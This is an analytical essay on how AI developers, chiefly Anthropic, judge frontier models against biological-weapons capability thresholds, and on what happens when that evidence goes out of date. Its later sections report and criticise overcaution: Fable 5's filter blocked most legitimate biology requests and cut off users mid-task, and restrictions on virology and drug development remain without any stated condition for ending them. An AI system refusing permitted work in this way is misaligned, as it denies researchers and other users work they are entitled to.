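Large trials take longer than developers have between finishing a model and releasing it, so release decisions rest partly on evidence about older models, and that evidence becomes more outdated after the release. This matters more when the developer can't reverse the decision, as when it releases a model for people to download, than when it sets a filter that it can relax later if it proves too strict.

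### What the rules say about old results

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union all expect new evidence when a model has changed enough, but they define "enough" differently.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 explains that the company must publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. This threshold is not numerical, but an earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Since February 2026, the policy has also required a Risk Report covering all of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

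OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and major changes to how people can use an existing one, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. It therefore covers some of the ways evidence can expire without a new model, but not the case where users get better at using the same product.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties its safety margin to the testing schedule. Early alerts are meant to go off if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Such a margin has to grow when progress speeds up. A margin that covered three months at the pace of Anthropic's models between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have lasted about five weeks at their pace between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

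The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets a time limit, requiring companies that sign it to send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability. A company can skip an update if the model's abilities and tools have not changed, so its reports could miss gains from users' growing skill. However, the company must still update the report when it has reason to think its original justification no longer holds.

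Developers also have to decide when an old result can stand in for a new test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company may skip costly work such as uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier". In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's frontier and so belonged in this category, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because if a strong model is below a threshold, a weaker one should be too.

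Reassuring results about one model can be applied only to weaker models, and worrying results only to stronger ones. Anthropic applies worrying results this way when it gives a new model the safeguards it gave a less capable predecessor. It could not use reassuring results from Mythos 5 to clear Mythos 5.1.

The developer also has to know which model is weaker at the relevant task, and small changes in a test can reverse the ranking. Anthropic updated its setup for the VCT in 2026. Under the old setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and they probably are. But a company that used VCT rank to decide which model's results covered the other would have reversed its decision solely because of the new setup.

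### Anthropic's four judgments in 2026

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and then to use them. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole project without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

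CB-1 no longer affects much. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed it, but treats its leading models as if they had. The difficult decisions of 2026 were about CB-2.

*Section 2* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model Anthropic assessed under a revised policy with less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Anthropic judged the model below CB-2. In June it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

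The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the other three teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

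Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the exercise was too small to establish that. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places 20% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about who was better. Every team also used the model, so the exercise didn't measure the specialists' usual advantage, which would have been easy to erase if it was small.

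Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold because it rarely produced ideas that experts considered new and had poor strategic judgment, sometimes carrying out plans after noticing their flaws. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory. It concluded that the model could probably speed up expert teams and make them more likely to succeed, and that the risk was low but higher than for any earlier model.

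Anthropic then added safeguards that the threshold did not require. It released the model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that sent biology requests to an older model. It released a version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5, only to approved users.

On 1 September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards. This time it ran the crop exercise with five teams, and the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the other three. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Biologists who had tried to get dangerous help from both models rated Mythos 5.1 no more useful than Mythos 5, although automated tests showed modest gains.

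Part of that difference may be because the experts used an earlier copy of Mythos 5.1 that had no safety training. Anthropic suspects that this copy had worse judgment than the finished model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Its results for the model also include no comparison with people who had only the internet, whereas the June tests had at least compared seven chemists who used the model with three who did not.

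Experts complained of invented citations in the June release. By the September release, the model almost never invented them, though it sometimes misdescribed what a real paper had found. Anthropic had predicted that better tools and prompts would reduce invented citations, and had not treated them as one of its main reasons for placing the model below CB-2. The weaknesses Anthropic did rely on, in originality and judgment, lasted longer.

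These weaknesses were still present in November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", and agrees that the model is below CB-2. In the new exercises, no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. The 72.5-day estimate for Mythos 5 came from a different task, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 saves less time.

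These judgments look reasonable, but outsiders can check little about them. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to state what result would have put a model over the threshold, and doubts that the company's method would catch a sudden change in advance. Each model was a modest improvement on the last, but a company that compares every model only with its predecessor could keep finding modest improvements until its models were well past the point that would have worried it at the start.

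OpenAI has a similar difficulty. Its nearest equivalent to CB-2 is the "Critical" threshold in its 2025 framework, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process using tools, without human intervention. The laboratory simulation OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had no set score that would indicate concerning uplift. Such a test can inform OpenAI's judgment, but nobody else can use it to tell when that judgment should change.

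### What outside reviewers found

The outside reviewers who agreed in September that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2 also criticised Anthropic for relying on so few experts, possibly fewer than ten. More importantly, they expect expert exercises, which are slow, to become impractical or outdated as models improve faster. They noted that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since late May. Yet Anthropic considers automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", because they don't capture how a model performs in real research. If developers drop the expert exercises, they lose the evidence that decided all of these cases, but they may have to delay releases to keep them.

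The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of biological sequence design understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours and a limit of one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources. Anthropic had run the task with 24 hours and two million tokens, which partly answers the objection. But in that version the model could read earlier attempts and their scores, so nobody can tell how much the larger budget alone helped.

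Anthropic had let outside testers use a version of Mythos 5.1 to assess the risks of autonomous AI, but it disclosed no similar outside assessment for biology. The reviewers thought this was hard to justify when the company's own confidence had fallen. They are right, especially because the evidence was mostly expert opinion, which readers can't check by rerunning a test. The November exercises involved more people, with 16 in each of two scenarios, but a larger panel doesn't make an assessment independent.

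### Release first and test later?

To address the mismatch in timing, METR's researcher on the wet-lab trial proposes that developers release models based on benchmarks, with trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. If a trial found a problem, developers would tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

Suppose a trial opens every six months and produces results three months later, which would be much faster than the 2025 trial. If a model were released just after one trial opened, there would be no result for it for almost nine months. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, so by then the model would probably have several successors.

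The trial would still be useful if it found a large effect, because that finding would also apply to stronger models. Developers could strengthen the filters on every current model without repeating the trial. A null result would be much less useful, because it would not show that newer models are safe.

It also accepts some risk during the wait. METR's researcher thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of the added risk. If crossing both of Righetti's thresholds raised the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, nine months at the higher level would add about 0.6 percentage points. That increase would matter despite being easy to overlook, and the true figure could well be several times higher or lower.

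METR's researcher acknowledges that the plan fails when a developer can't reverse a release, when the stakes between trials are too high, or when the next trial is too far away. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because a trial can reveal a problem that the developer can no longer fix.

Releasing a model is only partly reversible, even if the model stays on the developer's computers. Filters added later can't take back a plan that someone has already obtained. The developer could also lose control of the model. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated and well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority.

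For open weights, the evidence has to remain good enough for as long as people might use the model, including after further training and with tools that don't exist yet. OpenAI's attempt to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss before releasing it was sensible. A developer could also release in stages, offering a model through its own service first and publishing the weights only if a trial of people using it without filters finds an acceptably small effect. Researchers who need their own copy would have to wait, perhaps for most of a year. The developer would still need to leave a margin for later improvements, but it could base that margin on evidence about people rather than on benchmarks alone.

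### Acting before there is proof

The best practical reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. METR's researcher distinguishes the date when a company should start developing them from the date when they must work reliably. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that began work only after a trial showed danger would add those months to the months the trial had taken. Using safeguards early also lets developers find mistakes while the stakes are lower.

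Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that many harmless ones would fail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. When the filter detected a biology request, an older model answered instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task and reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke.

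Two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the filter and reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. After that, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork usually passed it.

False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose ten out of a million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches nearly all of them but also blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop about ten dangerous ones. Cutting false alarms by 85% would be a great improvement, but the filter would still block about 1,500 legitimate requests, or 150 for each dangerous one.

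Counting requests also doesn't show whom the filter hinders. After the August update, Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Researchers in those fields could use a better model to make vaccines and medicines, and some of their work would reduce the harm from an epidemic, whatever its cause. The 85% figure doesn't measure how much of that research the filter delayed.

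Anthropic's remedy is to check who is asking for access. When it launched Fable 5.2 in November, it kept strong biology safeguards on the public model and let organisations doing biomedical research apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this programme as recently expanded. Applying may be a minor inconvenience for an established laboratory, but a student, an independent researcher or a small company may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate, so the burden can remain high for some people even when it falls on average.

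Critics can also object that the case made for the filters goes further than the published evidence supports. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Supporting that claim requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources. In the weapons-related tests among Anthropic's June results, the only group with internet access alone was the three chemists, who are too few to support such a broad claim and were not working on biology. Anthropic may have better evidence that it can't safely publish, which is another reason to let an independent assessor see it.

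The benefit of a filter also depends on what other models are available. If another company's model or an open-weight one gives the same help, filtering Fable 5's answers inconveniences biologists without stopping a determined attacker. Filters are most valuable when a model is well ahead of the others, and that lead may last only months. So the argument for a safeguard can also go out of date, even if the finding that the model is dangerous remains true.

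On balance, the case for early safeguards on a leading closed model is still stronger, but it depends on developers relaxing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filter quickly, but it did so because the filter had become better at recognising harmless requests, not because new evidence had shown the model to be less dangerous. When it announced the change, it named no test result that would lead it to lift the remaining restrictions on virology or drug development. Setting a date for reviewing those restrictions, and a result that would end them, would give biologists some protection against restrictions that remain after the evidence for them is out of date.
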